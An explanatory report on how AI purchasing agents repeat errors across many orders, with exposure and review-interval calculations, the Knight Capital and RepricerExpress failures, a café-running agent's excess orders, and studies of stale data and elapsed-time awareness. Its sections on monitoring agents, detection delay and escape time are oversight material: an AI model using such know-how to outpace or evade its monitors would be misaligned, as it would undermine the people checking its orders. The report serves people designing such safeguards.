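# How AI purchasing agents repeat mistakes across many orders, and how to catch them early

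## How purchasing agents work and why their mistakes repeat

A purchasing agent is software built on an AI model that chooses goods and places orders for a person or a company. Unlike a chatbot that recommends a product and leaves a human to buy it, a purchasing agent also completes the checkout and pays. A company might use one to restock supplies, and a household might use one to reorder groceries or to buy something when its price falls. The market is young, and Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm eMarketer that agents will complete $1.44 billion of US online retail sales from start to finish in 2026, a small share of the total.

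Purchasing agents can place orders faster than people check them, so one fault in the data or instructions can cause errors in many orders before anyone looks. For example, a restocking agent that places 200 orders a day, seven days a week, at an average of $150 each would place 1,400 orders worth $210,000 every week.

### One order from start to finish

Suppose the company's storeroom is running low on disposable gloves. The agent first reads its instruction, which a manager wrote months ago, to keep four weeks' supply of every item on the list and buy at the lowest price from approved suppliers. It then gets the number of boxes left from the company's inventory system, and prices and stock from the suppliers' catalogues. Next it chooses a product. This step relies most on the AI model, because two suppliers may describe the same gloves differently and pack them in different quantities.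 The agent orders twelve boxes at $12.50 each and pays with a stored card or on the company's account. Some days later the gloves arrive, somebody counts them, and the inventory figure goes up.

*The Ultimate Guide to Agentic Commerce* (Aviso, 2025) describes a very similar case. A maintenance system flags a shortage of industrial filters, and an agent asks suppliers for offers, compares price and delivery terms, picks a vendor and places the purchase order.

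Some shopping platforms split the last steps of a purchase into separate software commands. Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, gives agents one command to inspect a checkout, another to change details such as the address, and a third to place the order, which works only after the buyer has authorised it, according to The Paypers' *Shopify lets AI agents complete checkout via WebMCP*. This separation lets a person check the basket before the agent submits it, or confirm the payment with a fingerprint. A person can also cancel during a grace period or return the goods on arrival, but these steps only correct a mistake after the order has been placed. If delivery takes three days, an agent that places 200 orders a day will have placed another 600 by the time anyone opens the first box.

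### Approval of each purchase, or a standing instruction

People can authorise a purchasing agent in two basic ways. They can approve each purchase, in which case the agent prepares an order and waits for a person to accept it. Or they can give a standing instruction, which authorises many future purchases without anyone approving them individually. The Mills Review, a 2026 study of AI by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has names for the human role in each case. In the version that the payments company GoCardless adapted for *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026), an "approver" signs off what the AI has prepared, while an "observer" sets limits and monitors the outcomes.

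The restocking company uses a standing instruction because two hundred approvals a day, at one minute each, would take a member of staff more than three hours. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* argues more generally that the efficiency gains shrink if users must confirm every action.

Amazon's shopping assistant offers something close to both arrangements. Its Scheduled Actions function can put items in a cart for the customer to review before checkout, while Auto-Buy completes a purchase by itself once the product hits a target price, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (May 2026). Modern Retail tried Auto-Buy and reported in its *Marketplace Briefing* that the customer confirms once, by ticking a box when setting the price, and then has 24 hours to cancel before the item ships.

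Auto-Buy is more limited than a standing instruction. According to EcomCrew, a trade blog for Amazon sellers, each request covers one unit and lasts six months at most, and a customer can have only one active request per item. A customer who types $75 instead of $57 ends up with one overpriced pair of headphones. The restocking agent's instruction has no built-in end, so it authorises every future order for gloves.

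### What is on sale in late 2026

Most of the new consumer products still ask the user before buying. OpenAI released ChatGPT Wallet to US subscribers on its Pro plan on 13 November 2026, and every purchase requires a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Duet, in preview since 21 October, also makes online purchases with the user's approval, as The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* reports. In June, a Visa executive told Fortune (2026) that most agent purchases would at first keep a human in the loop.

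The exceptions are mostly American and come with conditions. Amazon has offered Auto-Buy to paying Prime members for some time. In Amazon's example, a customer tells the assistant to buy a pair of headphones at $75 or less, and it then completes the purchase with the customer's default payment method. Walmart announced its own scheme on 21 October in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026). The Straits Times reports that customers can require approval for each order or let the agent spend up to a set limit, such as $50, $100 or $200, without asking. etailment's *Walmart* (2026) adds that agents can buy without approval only through Walmart's "Agent Gateway", a dedicated connection for outside agents that opened in late November as an invitation-only test. Agents that reach Walmart any other way need a human's approval each time.

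Even inside the gateway, where Walmart's rules already permit unattended buying, the best-known agent still tends to check with the user first. Tom's Guide's *Walmart now lets Meta Muse AI do your Black Friday shopping* reports that this agent, Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September, paused to show the reviewer the choices before it completed the purchase. OpenAI intends to move toward unattended buying. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet That Allows AI Agents To Pay For You* (2026) says the company expects users to give what would be full standing instructions, approving whole groups of purchases in advance, limited by spending cap, type of goods or time period.

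There is little evidence about the actual use of purchasing agents. DoorDash and Uber have reported relatively few orders from agents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*. There is even less evidence about business buying, beyond announcements such as Mastercard's plan, described in Fortune, for agents that procure services on a company's behalf. But a company can connect its own agent to its suppliers' ordering systems without waiting for a consumer product, and it decides for itself whether anyone approves the orders.

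In the UK, fully autonomous buying was not readily available in April 2026. Downes's *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, written for the consumer group Which?, attributes this largely to payment rules that require "active consent" at the point of sale. Under these rules, the payer must prove their identity in at least two independent ways, drawn from something they know, something they have and something they are, and must be aware of the amount and the payee. This is awkward for an agent ordering next month's gloves, because the manager will not be at the checkout and nobody yet knows the price.

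Meta's AI shopper, Muse, arrived in Britain on 24 November, but Meta says it needs the user's approval before it completes a purchase, according to Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (2026). Days earlier, an agent had bought nine mini pizzas from Papa John's under a spending mandate agreed with Lloyds Bank, in a supervised test scheme called the FCA's sandbox. In September, GoCardless had collected a recurring charity donation through an agent in a separate FCA testing programme (GoCardless, 2026).

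General permission looks further off. A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK Payments* (2026) explains that a Treasury consultation, which closed on 6 October, asked how the rules on authentication, consent and liability should adapt to agents. It adds that the government has confirmed it will revoke the present authentication requirements so that the FCA can write more flexible ones. The apparent aim is to have the new regime in force by the end of 2028, but Mondaq's *To Modernity And Beyond!* (2026) suggests that even that date may slip. The obstacle is the payment, not the order, so a British company that buys on account and settles one invoice a month could probably already let an agent place 200 orders a day.

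### Single-event errors and systematic errors

A single-event error is a mistake whose cause affects only one order. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* recounts how Sebastian Heyneman, a startup founder, told an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent got him one for $30,000, which he could not afford. This was a single-event error because he gave the instruction once and it led to one bad purchase.

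A systematic error recurs in every order that shares its cause, which may be a data source, an instruction, a model version or a software fault. Whether an error is systematic doesn't depend on how much money is at stake. If Heyneman had left a standing instruction to book him a slot at every large conference, the agent could have ignored the price again each time. The model can also be the shared cause. In one test, nine AI models bought an obviously fake deal 65% of the time when it was first in the list and 34% of the time when it was elsewhere, according to Search Engine Journal's *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*.

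If each of the restocking agent's *n* = 1,400 weekly orders has a probability *p* = 0.01 of being wrong, the agent places an average of *np* = 14 wrong orders a week, worth $2,100. This average is the same whether or not the errors are related.

Suppose first that the mistakes are independent, so that one wrong order doesn't make the next more or less likely to be wrong. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical week is from the average, is then √(*np*(1 − *p*)) = √13.86, or about 4. A manager can budget for this much variation, since roughly three weeks in four bring between 10 and 18 wrong orders, and a week with more than 25 comes up about once in 400.

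Suppose instead that the only source of error is one shared cause, such as a broken price feed, with a 1% chance each week of making all 1,400 orders wrong. Each order still has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the average is still 14 wrong orders a week. But the standard deviation is now *n*√(*p*(1 − *p*)) = 1,400 × 0.0995, or about 139. In 99 weeks out of 100 there are no errors, and in the remaining week the company places $210,000 worth of wrong orders.

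| | Independent errors | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrong orders a week | 14 | 14 |
| Standard deviation | about 4 | about 139 |
| Usual week | 10 to 18 wrong orders | none |
| Bad week | more than 25, about once in 400 weeks | 1,400, about once in 100 weeks |

An error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent is safe to leave running, and a clean record is not much better. With the shared cause, the agent would be just as dangerous after a year without a wrong order as it was at the start, and the chance of such a year is 0.99^52, or about 59%.

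Real agents fall between these extremes. The correlation between errors in any two of the week's orders, *ρ*, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) is then *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]. Setting *ρ* to 0 or 1 gives the two results above. Even at *ρ* = 0.01, the standard deviation is about 14, nearly four times the figure for independent errors, because each order's errors are correlated with those of 1,399 others.

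For a restocking agent, three shared causes deserve particular attention.

- Stale data is data that was true when a system recorded it and is no longer true when the seller carries out the order, such as last week's price or a stock count from before the morning's delivery.
- A misread instruction goes wrong in the same way each time it applies, as when the agent takes "12" to mean twelve cases of gloves and the manager meant twelve boxes.
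- A repeated request happens when the connection drops after the supplier has received an order, and the agent, seeing no confirmation, sends it again.

### How a human buyer compares

People repeat errors too. A purchasing clerk with an out-of-date price list will overpay on every line of it. But at five minutes an order, she places only 96 in an eight-hour day, less than half of what the agent places, and she has a chance to notice something odd each time. In *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce*, Sfiris (2026) writes that human buyers interpret descriptions, notice changes, decide whether a policy applies, confirm the cart and contact support when a step fails. Sfiris argues that agents remove part of that buffer, and that a model can turn "a stale availability value into an action". The clerk may also catch an error when the warehouse calls about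 surplus gloves, or when she looks at the list afresh the next morning, but an agent has no such interruptions unless somebody arranges them.

The comparison is too generous to people in some respects. People already leave many arrangements unsupervised. For example, GoCardless points out that anyone who sets up a Direct Debit has delegated a recurring payment that they do not actively supervise. Reordering software with a fixed threshold and no AI model will also repeat a mistake for as long as the threshold is wrong.

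Human approval is not always an effective check either. Someone who has already approved 150 orders that day may not read the next one closely. Even a careful approver can judge only what is on the screen. According to ETV Bharat, ChatGPT Wallet shows the items, the total cost and the card. For the glove order, a screen like that would show twelve boxes at the correct price but not the twelve that arrived the day before.

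Software also has an advantage over the clerk. If someone sets it up to do so, it can record the data behind every order, compare each new order with the last thousand, and stop ordering at any hour.

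## How much goes wrong before a weekly review

A manager who gives an agent a standing instruction still has to look at its orders at some point. Suppose the manager of the restocking company does so every Monday morning. The review interval, meaning the time between two human checks, is then seven days, and an error that starts on Monday afternoon can run for almost all of it. The exposure is the value of the wrong orders that the agent places before somebody stops the error. A short formula gives an estimate:

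exposure = orders per day × share affected × average value × (days to detect + days to react)

The share affected is the fraction of orders that the fault makes wrong. The days to detect, or detection delay, run from the start of the fault to the first alarm. The days to react run from that alarm until the agent stops placing wrong orders, including the time it takes to reach someone with the authority to stop the agent.

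Suppose one supplier, which receives a tenth of the orders, raises its prices and the agent keeps reading the old list. The agent then places 200 × 0.10 = 20 wrong orders a day, worth 20 × $150 = $3,000. If the fault is equally likely to begin at any moment of the week, it runs for an average of 3.5 days before the Monday review, for an exposure of $10,500. A fault that begins just after a review runs for seven days, which raises the exposure to $21,000. Each day of reaction time after the review adds another $3,000.

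Nobody knows what share of orders a fault will affect before it occurs, so it makes sense to try several estimates. A broken feed that supplies every price would affect all 200 daily orders, worth $30,000 in total. The average order value should cover only the orders affected. If the agent orders cases of gloves instead of boxes, and a case holds ten boxes, a $150 order becomes a $1,500 one. Twenty such orders a day would also total $30,000, even though the other 90% of the agent's orders were fine.

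### Daily and hourly review

The obvious remedy is to check more often. The table shows the exposure for the fault that affects 10% of orders, assuming the agent orders at a steady rate day and night and the reviewer always spots the fault.

| Review interval | Average exposure | Worst exposure | Worst exposure with 12 hours to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | $10,500 | $21,000 | $22,500 |
| Daily | $1,500 | $3,000 | $4,500 |
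| Hourly | about $63 | $125 | $1,625 |

Reviewing orders daily instead of weekly cuts the exposure to one-seventh, and it doesn't have to take more work. At one minute per order, reading the week's 1,400 orders takes about 23 hours, whether the manager does it all at once or over seven days.

Hourly review would reduce exposure much further, but only if someone acts at once. If they take 12 hours to react, nearly all of the remaining exposure comes from that delay, and checking every minute would hardly reduce it. Someone would also have to read about eight orders an hour through the night, a job better suited to monitoring software than to a person.

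### Exposure and final loss

The company will usually lose less than the exposure. In the price-list example, the storeroom needed the goods anyway. If the agent paid $150 for an order that another approved supplier would have filled for $138, the company lost $12. Over 140 wrong orders, the loss comes to $1,680, or 8% of the $21,000 exposure. If the agent had bought gloves in a size nobody wears, the loss could be close to the full $21,000, plus the cost of sending them back.

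The loss can also be greater than the exposure. The formula counts only orders that the agent should not have placed, but a fault can also stop it from placing orders that it should have. If the inventory system shows forty boxes of gloves when there are none, the agent doesn't reorder, and the formula misses the loss, which is the work that people can't do without gloves.

Cancellation reduces the loss only when someone finds the error quickly. Suppose every supplier accepts cancellations for 24 hours, as Amazon does with Auto-Buy. After a fault has run for seven days, the manager can cancel only the last 20 of the 140 wrong orders. The company has to use, return or write off the goods from the other 120, worth $18,000. With daily review and an immediate reaction, the manager can cancel every wrong order, because all of them are less than 24 hours old. If she takes 12 hours to react, the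 fault produces 30 wrong orders, ten of which are too old to cancel.

Reviewing daily instead of weekly can therefore cut losses by more than a factor of seven. If the review interval plus the reaction time is shorter than the cancellation window, the final loss from this kind of error can fall to almost nothing.

### What a sample can miss

These figures assume that the manager reads every order, which takes 23 hours. A manager without that much time might instead read a random sample of 50 each Monday, which takes less than an hour.

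A smaller fault that affects 2% of orders produces four wrong orders a day and 28 a week, worth $4,200. A sample of 50 orders has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of containing none of them, and so a 64% chance of containing at least one. The chance of exactly one is 37% (50 × 0.02 × 0.98^49), which leaves only a 26% chance of two or more.

A single wrong order looks like an isolated error, so the manager corrects it, perhaps complains to the supplier, and moves on. If she sees two orders with similar mistakes, she is more likely to suspect a shared cause.

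If the fault begins just after a review and she investigates at the first wrong order she sees, it runs for 7 ÷ 0.64, or about 11 days on average, and the exposure is about $6,600. If she investigates only when two wrong orders turn up in the same sample, it runs for nearly four weeks and the exposure is about $15,900. The fault that affects 10% of orders has a 97% chance of appearing at least twice in a sample of 50, and its exposure is about $21,700 if she also waits for two wrong orders. The smaller fault affects a fifth as many orders, but its exposure is almost three quarters as large because it stays hidden for longer.

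A larger sample helps, but the manager would need to read about 236 orders, or four hours' work, to have a 95% chance of seeing the 2% fault at least twice. She can save time by treating each wrong order as a possible systematic error until she has looked at a few others from the same supplier or under the same instruction. This still depends on her recognising a wrong order, and an order at last month's price may look normal.

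### Knight Capital, 2012

The best-documented example of software repeating a costly error is the failure at Knight Capital, a US broker that used an automated router to send customers' orders to stock exchanges. The main account of the failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of the findings.

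In late July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned it on. The function split each customer order into smaller ones, and a counter was supposed to stop it once it had bought or sold enough shares. But Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function.

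When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server therefore kept sending orders for trades it had already completed. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million on these positions, about 7% of their combined value, and the loss caused it significant capital problems. The SEC (2013) also announced a $12 million settlement.

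Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the disused function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. According to the SEC, the emails gave Knight a chance to find and fix the fault before the market opened.

At the opening, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders, and the account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from. The router kept trading while the technology team looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off the old function on those as well.

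Most of the 45 minutes seems to count as reaction time in the exposure formula. More frequent checks would have helped little, because people could already see the problem but did not know how to stop it.

Knight had received a smaller warning the year before. In October 2011 one of its trading desks kept using test data from a weekend exercise when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system, but the SEC found that the firm did not consider more broadly whether its controls could stop wrong orders, and that it had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

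### RepricerExpress, 2014

RepricerExpress was a tool that adjusted sellers' prices on Amazon's UK site to keep them competitive. For about an hour on the evening of Friday 12 December 2014, it cut the price of many goods to as little as a penny. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) describes a loop in which the software kept lowering its own prices, but Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) reported on the same day that the cause was unclear. Sellers could set a minimum price for each item, but this safeguard failed, according to Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?*.

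Fortune reported that one seller claimed on an Amazon message board to have lost $15,000 of stock within 40 minutes. The owner of Go2Games, a video games retailer, told Channel 4 News that customers had paid £146.59 for goods worth £10,990.78, which his company had shipped.

Here too the potential loss was much larger than the final loss. Amazon said it had cancelled the "vast majority" of the orders immediately and at no cost to sellers. It could not cancel orders that had already left the warehouse, so sellers who shipped quickly were especially vulnerable. RepricerExpress was still restoring the original prices after 11 that night, and by Sunday it was unclear whether the company had found the cause.

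### How an AI agent differs

Unlike an AI purchasing agent, both of these systems followed fixed rules, so the same conditions produced the same mistake every time. An AI model may interpret the same instruction differently at different times, so a fault might spoil two orders in a hundred with no obvious pattern. That would limit the damage per day, but people checking a small sample of orders would probably miss it.

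The restocking agent is also much slower than Knight's router. It would place about six orders in the 45 minutes that the router needed for over 4 million trades. The restocking company has hours or days to react, and buying too many gloves will not move their market price. It may also be able to use the goods it ordered by mistake, whereas the RepricerExpress sellers lost their stock.

The comparison holds better for how the companies responded. Knight had warning emails and a limit on the account, but neither stopped the orders. A company could easily make the same mistake with an AI agent, for example by sending alerts to an inbox that nobody reads at weekends.

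### The closest case with an AI agent

A limited search found no documented case of a commercial purchasing agent repeating the same error across many orders. These agents are new, and a company that lost money this way would have little reason to publicise it, so the lack of a published case is only weak evidence that the problem is rare.

The closest example is an experimental café that Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents with real money, opened in Stockholm in April 2026. An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini model, managed nearly everything except making and serving the coffee. Associated Press' *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026) reports that Mona ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves, four first-aid kits and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu required. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, the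 software developer Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account, which says Mona also ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

Mona bought too much bread on some days, but on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu, according to Futurism's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. The exposure formula would not count those missing orders.

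Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs, quoted in Futurism, suggested a shared cause. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the record of an earlier order drops out of the window, Mona no longer has the information that it already bought the goods. If Petersson is right, the error is systematic and could affect any item the café buys repeatedly.

But she was speculating. Forgetting earlier orders might explain a surplus of gloves, but not eggs that nobody could cook. The reports give only total quantities, so it is unclear whether the 3,000 gloves came from one bad order or several. The personal blog astral100 gives a more direct example of repetition, in which ten orders to suppliers within 48 hours wasted 1,000 Swedish kronor in delivery fees, but a personal blog is weak evidence.

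The café is also tiny. In November it was still losing money and made fewer than ten sales on most days (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). This case shows that an agent can place a series of bad orders with real suppliers, but a company can't use it to estimate how often that will happen.

Most of the other stories about agents' shopping mistakes concern a single order. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes an investor, Matt Smith, whose agent put four cartons of eggs, 72 in total, in his grocery basket although eggs were not on his list. Smith had checked out the basket himself, so human approval didn't prevent the mistake. When he asked the agent why it had chosen them, it could find no note of the reason. As far as anyone knows, the mistake happened only once. If it happened under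 a standing instruction, the missing note would make it much harder to work out whether next week's order would be wrong too.

### How quickly someone must find the error

Knight's staff saw the problem but had too little time to deal with it. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) state this as a general condition in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, so it is useful here for its reasoning.

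In Chapter 4, an agent has started to misbehave and is moving towards the edge of a safe range. The escape time, which is how long it takes to reach that edge, equals the remaining margin divided by the speed at which the error uses it up. Monitoring works only if the expected detection delay plus the reaction time is shorter than the escape time.

Suppose the restocking company can accept $9,000 of wrong orders from any one fault. At $3,000 a day, the escape time is three days. A weekly review is too slow, because detecting a fault takes 3.5 days on average, before anyone reacts. With a daily review, detection takes half a day on average and reacting takes another half day, which is well within the limit.

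Nagaraj and Lee also give a formula for the expected detection delay:

expected delay = Δ × (½ + log(1/α) / 𝒟)

Here Δ is the time between checks, α is the tolerated level of false alarms, and 𝒟 measures how much each check reveals about the fault. The ½ reflects that a fault starts, on average, halfway between two checks, which gives the same 3.5 days for a weekly review. The other term is the number of further checks needed before the evidence is strong enough to raise an alarm. It is close to zero when one check is enough, but can be much larger than the ½ when each check reveals little, as when a manager samples 50 orders for a 2% fault.

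Nagaraj and Lee's worked example is a trading agent that drifts towards its borrowing limit and would reach it in 20 seconds. A monitor checks the agent every tenth of a second. Each check reveals little, so raising the alarm takes about 35 checks, or 3.5 seconds. The reaction takes another twentieth of a second, by which time the agent has used less than a fifth of its margin. With a check every 30 seconds, the same formula gives a delay of over 17 minutes, by which time the agent has long passed the limit. Making each check more accurate does not help if the checks are too far apart. Nagaraj and Lee call their rule a Nyquist condition, after the signal-processing principle that a recorder must sample a signal often enough to capture it.

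The condition uses an average delay, and a company that only just meets it is not safe. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, when detection and reaction take exactly as long as the escape time, the agent still leaves the safe range at least half the time. The condition also applies only to reversible errors. Nagaraj and Lee count a payment that has gone out as irreversible, and argue that only prevention, such as removing the agent's power to make the payment, can reduce that risk. Faster review can therefore prevent a purchasing agent's next wrong order, but it can't undo an order that the supplier refuses to cancel or take back.

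### Choosing a review interval

The exposure formula also works backwards. If a company decides how much it can afford to lose, it can find the longest acceptable time between reviews:

longest interval = tolerable loss ÷ daily value of wrong orders − days to react

This rule is cautious because it treats the whole exposure as lost and assumes that the fault begins just after a review. If the tolerable loss is $9,000, wrong orders total $3,000 a day and reacting takes half a day, the rule allows 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 days between reviews. The manager could review the orders every other day, if she reads enough of them to find the fault at the first review.

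If every supplier accepts cancellations for 24 hours, she can wait 3.5 days instead of 2.5, since she can cancel the last day's orders. She should not use the average delay to justify a longer interval, because although the average exposure stays within $9,000 for intervals of up to five days, about half of all faults would cost more than that at five days.

The calculation also has to use the actual time between reviews, not the scheduled time. If the manager goes on holiday and nobody covers two of her Monday reviews, a fault could run for three weeks, and the worst-case exposure rises from $21,000 to $63,000.

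For some faults, even very frequent reviews aren't enough. If a broken feed affects every order, the agent places $30,000 of wrong orders a day and reaches the $9,000 limit in a little over seven hours. A company that needs half a day to react will exceed that limit even if it spots the fault immediately. To stay within it, the company has to react faster, cap the agent's total spending or have software stop the orders automatically.

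A weekly review is enough for a household whose agent places three orders a week. If the orders cost $60 each and all of them are wrong, the household could lose $180 a week. A household that could tolerate a loss of $200 can wait almost eight days between reviews, assuming it can turn the agent off in a few minutes. Three orders are quick to read, so there is no need to sample, and whoever unpacks the groceries will probably notice a mistake before the review anyway. A daily check would find no new orders on at least four days out of seven. A weekly review would not be enough if the same agent could buy a $2,000 laptop, because one wrong order would cost ten times what the household can tolerate and could happen the day after a review.

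## Checking that prices, stock and other data are current

The order for twelve boxes of gloves depends on at least six kinds of data: the price, the stock in the storeroom and at the supplier, the number of gloves in a box, the supplier's terms (such as delivery charges), the delivery address, and stored preferences such as size and material. Any of these can go out of date, and the harm can range from a few dollars lost per order, if the price is old, to every parcel going to the wrong building, if the address is.

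### Where data goes stale

A purchasing agent usually works from copies of the supplier's and the company's records, and the copies can fall behind in several places.

- A feed is a file or stream of prices and stock levels that a supplier sends at intervals. If the program that produces it stops, the last file stays in place and the feed is frozen.
- A cache is a temporary copy that software keeps so that it doesn't have to request the same data twice. Someone who sets it to expire after 24 hours instead of 24 minutes leaves the agent with yesterday's stock levels.
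- The agent's conversation history holds the catalogue pages and stock counts it has read in the current session. A price stays in the history after the supplier changes it.
- Long-term memory carries facts such as an address or a preferred brand from one session to the next, and it can hold the old address and the new one side by side.

Software normally reports an error when a request gets no answer or an answer in the wrong format. A frozen feed still returns data in the right format, so it raises no error message. An agent that requests the price of gloves gets $12.50, which looks plausible because it was correct last week. A complete outage is safer in this respect, since an agent that can't get a price can't place the order.

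### How age and waiting time add up

Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, distinguish between data that is current when an AI model makes a decision and a decision that is still right when somebody carries it out. They describe each decision with six timestamps. For the glove order, these might be:

| Timestamp | Meaning | Glove order |
|---|---|---|
| *t*_w | Someone writes the data | Monday 09:00, supplier sets the price at $12.50 |
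| *t*_v | Someone or something last verifies it | Thursday 20:00, if the feed is working |
| *t*_d | The agent decides | Thursday 20:00 |
| *t*_r | Last chance to change the decision | Friday 07:00 |
| *t*_a | The decision takes effect | Friday 08:00, supplier processes the order |
| *t*_e | Someone sees the outcome | Monday, the gloves and the invoice arrive |

The age of the data when the supplier acts is its age at the decision, *t*_d − *t*_v, plus the wait until action, *t*_a − *t*_d. If a fact changes at a constant average rate λ, then:

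chance that it still holds = exp(−λ × (age at decision + wait until action))

Suppose the price of gloves changes every 10 days on average, so λ is 0.1 per day, and the supplier processes the order 12 hours after the agent decides. With fresh data, the chance that the price still holds is exp(−0.1 × 0.5), or 95%. If the feed stopped updating a week before the decision, the chance is exp(−0.1 × 7.5), or 47%.

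Merimi and colleagues call the 95% a freshness ceiling. A better feed can't raise it, because the remaining 5% comes entirely from the wait, but cutting the wait to one hour would raise it to 99.6%.

A frozen feed affects a growing share of orders, whereas the exposure estimates for a weekly review assumed a fixed share. If all the company's prices change at this rate, about 440 of the 1,400 orders in the first week after the freeze will use a price that is out of date when the supplier acts, compared with about 70 when the feed works. The first day's orders look almost normal, so a manager who checks a few of them may conclude that the feed is working.

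An order also depends on more than one fact, and if the facts change independently, their rates add. Suppose the gloves also go in or out of stock at the supplier every five days on average, a rate of 0.2 per day, which brings the combined rate to 0.3. Even with fresh data and a 12-hour wait, the chance that neither the price nor the availability changes is exp(−0.3 × 0.5), or 86%.

The formula's weak point is that it assumes a constant rate of change, and Merimi and colleagues acknowledge that real facts change in bursts. If a supplier revises its whole price list on the first of each month, a week-old price is safe to use on the 20th but probably wrong on the 2nd. A company that knows the supplier's schedule should use it instead of the average rate.

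### News that arrives after the decision

If something changes between a decision and the action that follows, only later information can reveal it. To test whether models use such information, Merimi and colleagues generated three sets of fictional decisions, 313 in total, including restaurant visits, train journeys and orders. Up to three days passed between decision and action, and each decision had a preferred option and an acceptable fallback. Invented notices then arrived, and some made the preferred option unusable.

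In one case, an assistant chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40 the grid operator announces emergency works at a substation that supplies the restaurant's district. The restaurant will have no power, but the notice names only the substation.

Without any later news, accuracy was 45.5%, 36% and 50% in the three sets, exactly the share of decisions that should have stayed the same. This follows from the design, because decisions don't change without news and the generator set how many should change. These figures don't measure how often real orders go wrong.

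The results with later news are more informative. In the set with indirect notices like the one about the substation, three models switched to the fallback 91% to 100% of the time once the decisive notice reached them. Getting the notice to them was harder. A text search that compared notices with the original decision found every notice that named the option or its district, but only 37.5% of those that used another name for the district and 12.5% of those that named something further upstream, like the substation. When a model had listed events that would spoil the plan while making the original decision, the same kind of search delivered 92% of all decisive notices.

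Weaker models also reacted to news that didn't matter. When a disruption had ended before the planned activity began, Ministral 8B, a small model, and the much larger Qwen3-235B still abandoned every decision, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept all of them. An agent that made this mistake might cancel the glove order because of a delivery strike that was already over.

Real supplier notices are longer and vaguer than these synthetic ones, so the percentages may not apply to them. But a company can use the same method by recording what each open order depends on, such as the supplier, price list and delivery firm, and checking new notices against that record for as long as the order can be cancelled.

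### Whether agents notice that time has passed

Keeping prices current would be simpler if the model knew when to look them up again. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether 18 models knew when to recheck information. They built 1,864 conversations across 76 scenarios, from stock markets to published regulations. In each one, an agent had already looked something up or taken an action, and the user asked a follow-up question after a short, medium or long gap. At least five people judged whether the agent should check again or answer from what it already had. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases on which the judges were confident, and scored the models so that random guessing would earn 50%.

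Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%, which is unsurprising because it couldn't tell how much time had passed. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. Most models checked more often when they had timestamps, including when the old answer was still fine. Among the Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning, fewer than 4% of the traces contained a timestamp.

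Briefly reminding the models to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Extra training on the task produced large gains. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but an instruction such as "always use current prices" still looks like a weak safeguard.

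Newer models also rely on old data that is still in their conversation history. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a shop's settings and finds that orders of 100 or more get free shipping. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50, but when the agent is asked about an order of 60, it answers that the order doesn't qualify.

In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues gave three models 40 questions whose answers were in local files. Each agent read a file with an altered fact, and the test software restored the correct version immediately after the read. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 40.

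| What happened after the file changed | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| The agent received a notice of the change | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| The agent had to view the old and new text before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Software updated or removed the old text | 40 | 40 | 40 |

All three models answered every question correctly when the files never changed, so the questions weren't too hard. The logs for GLM 5.2 show why the notices had a limited effect. After a notice, the agent was right in 17 of 18 cases when it read the file again, but in only 6 of 22 when it didn't.

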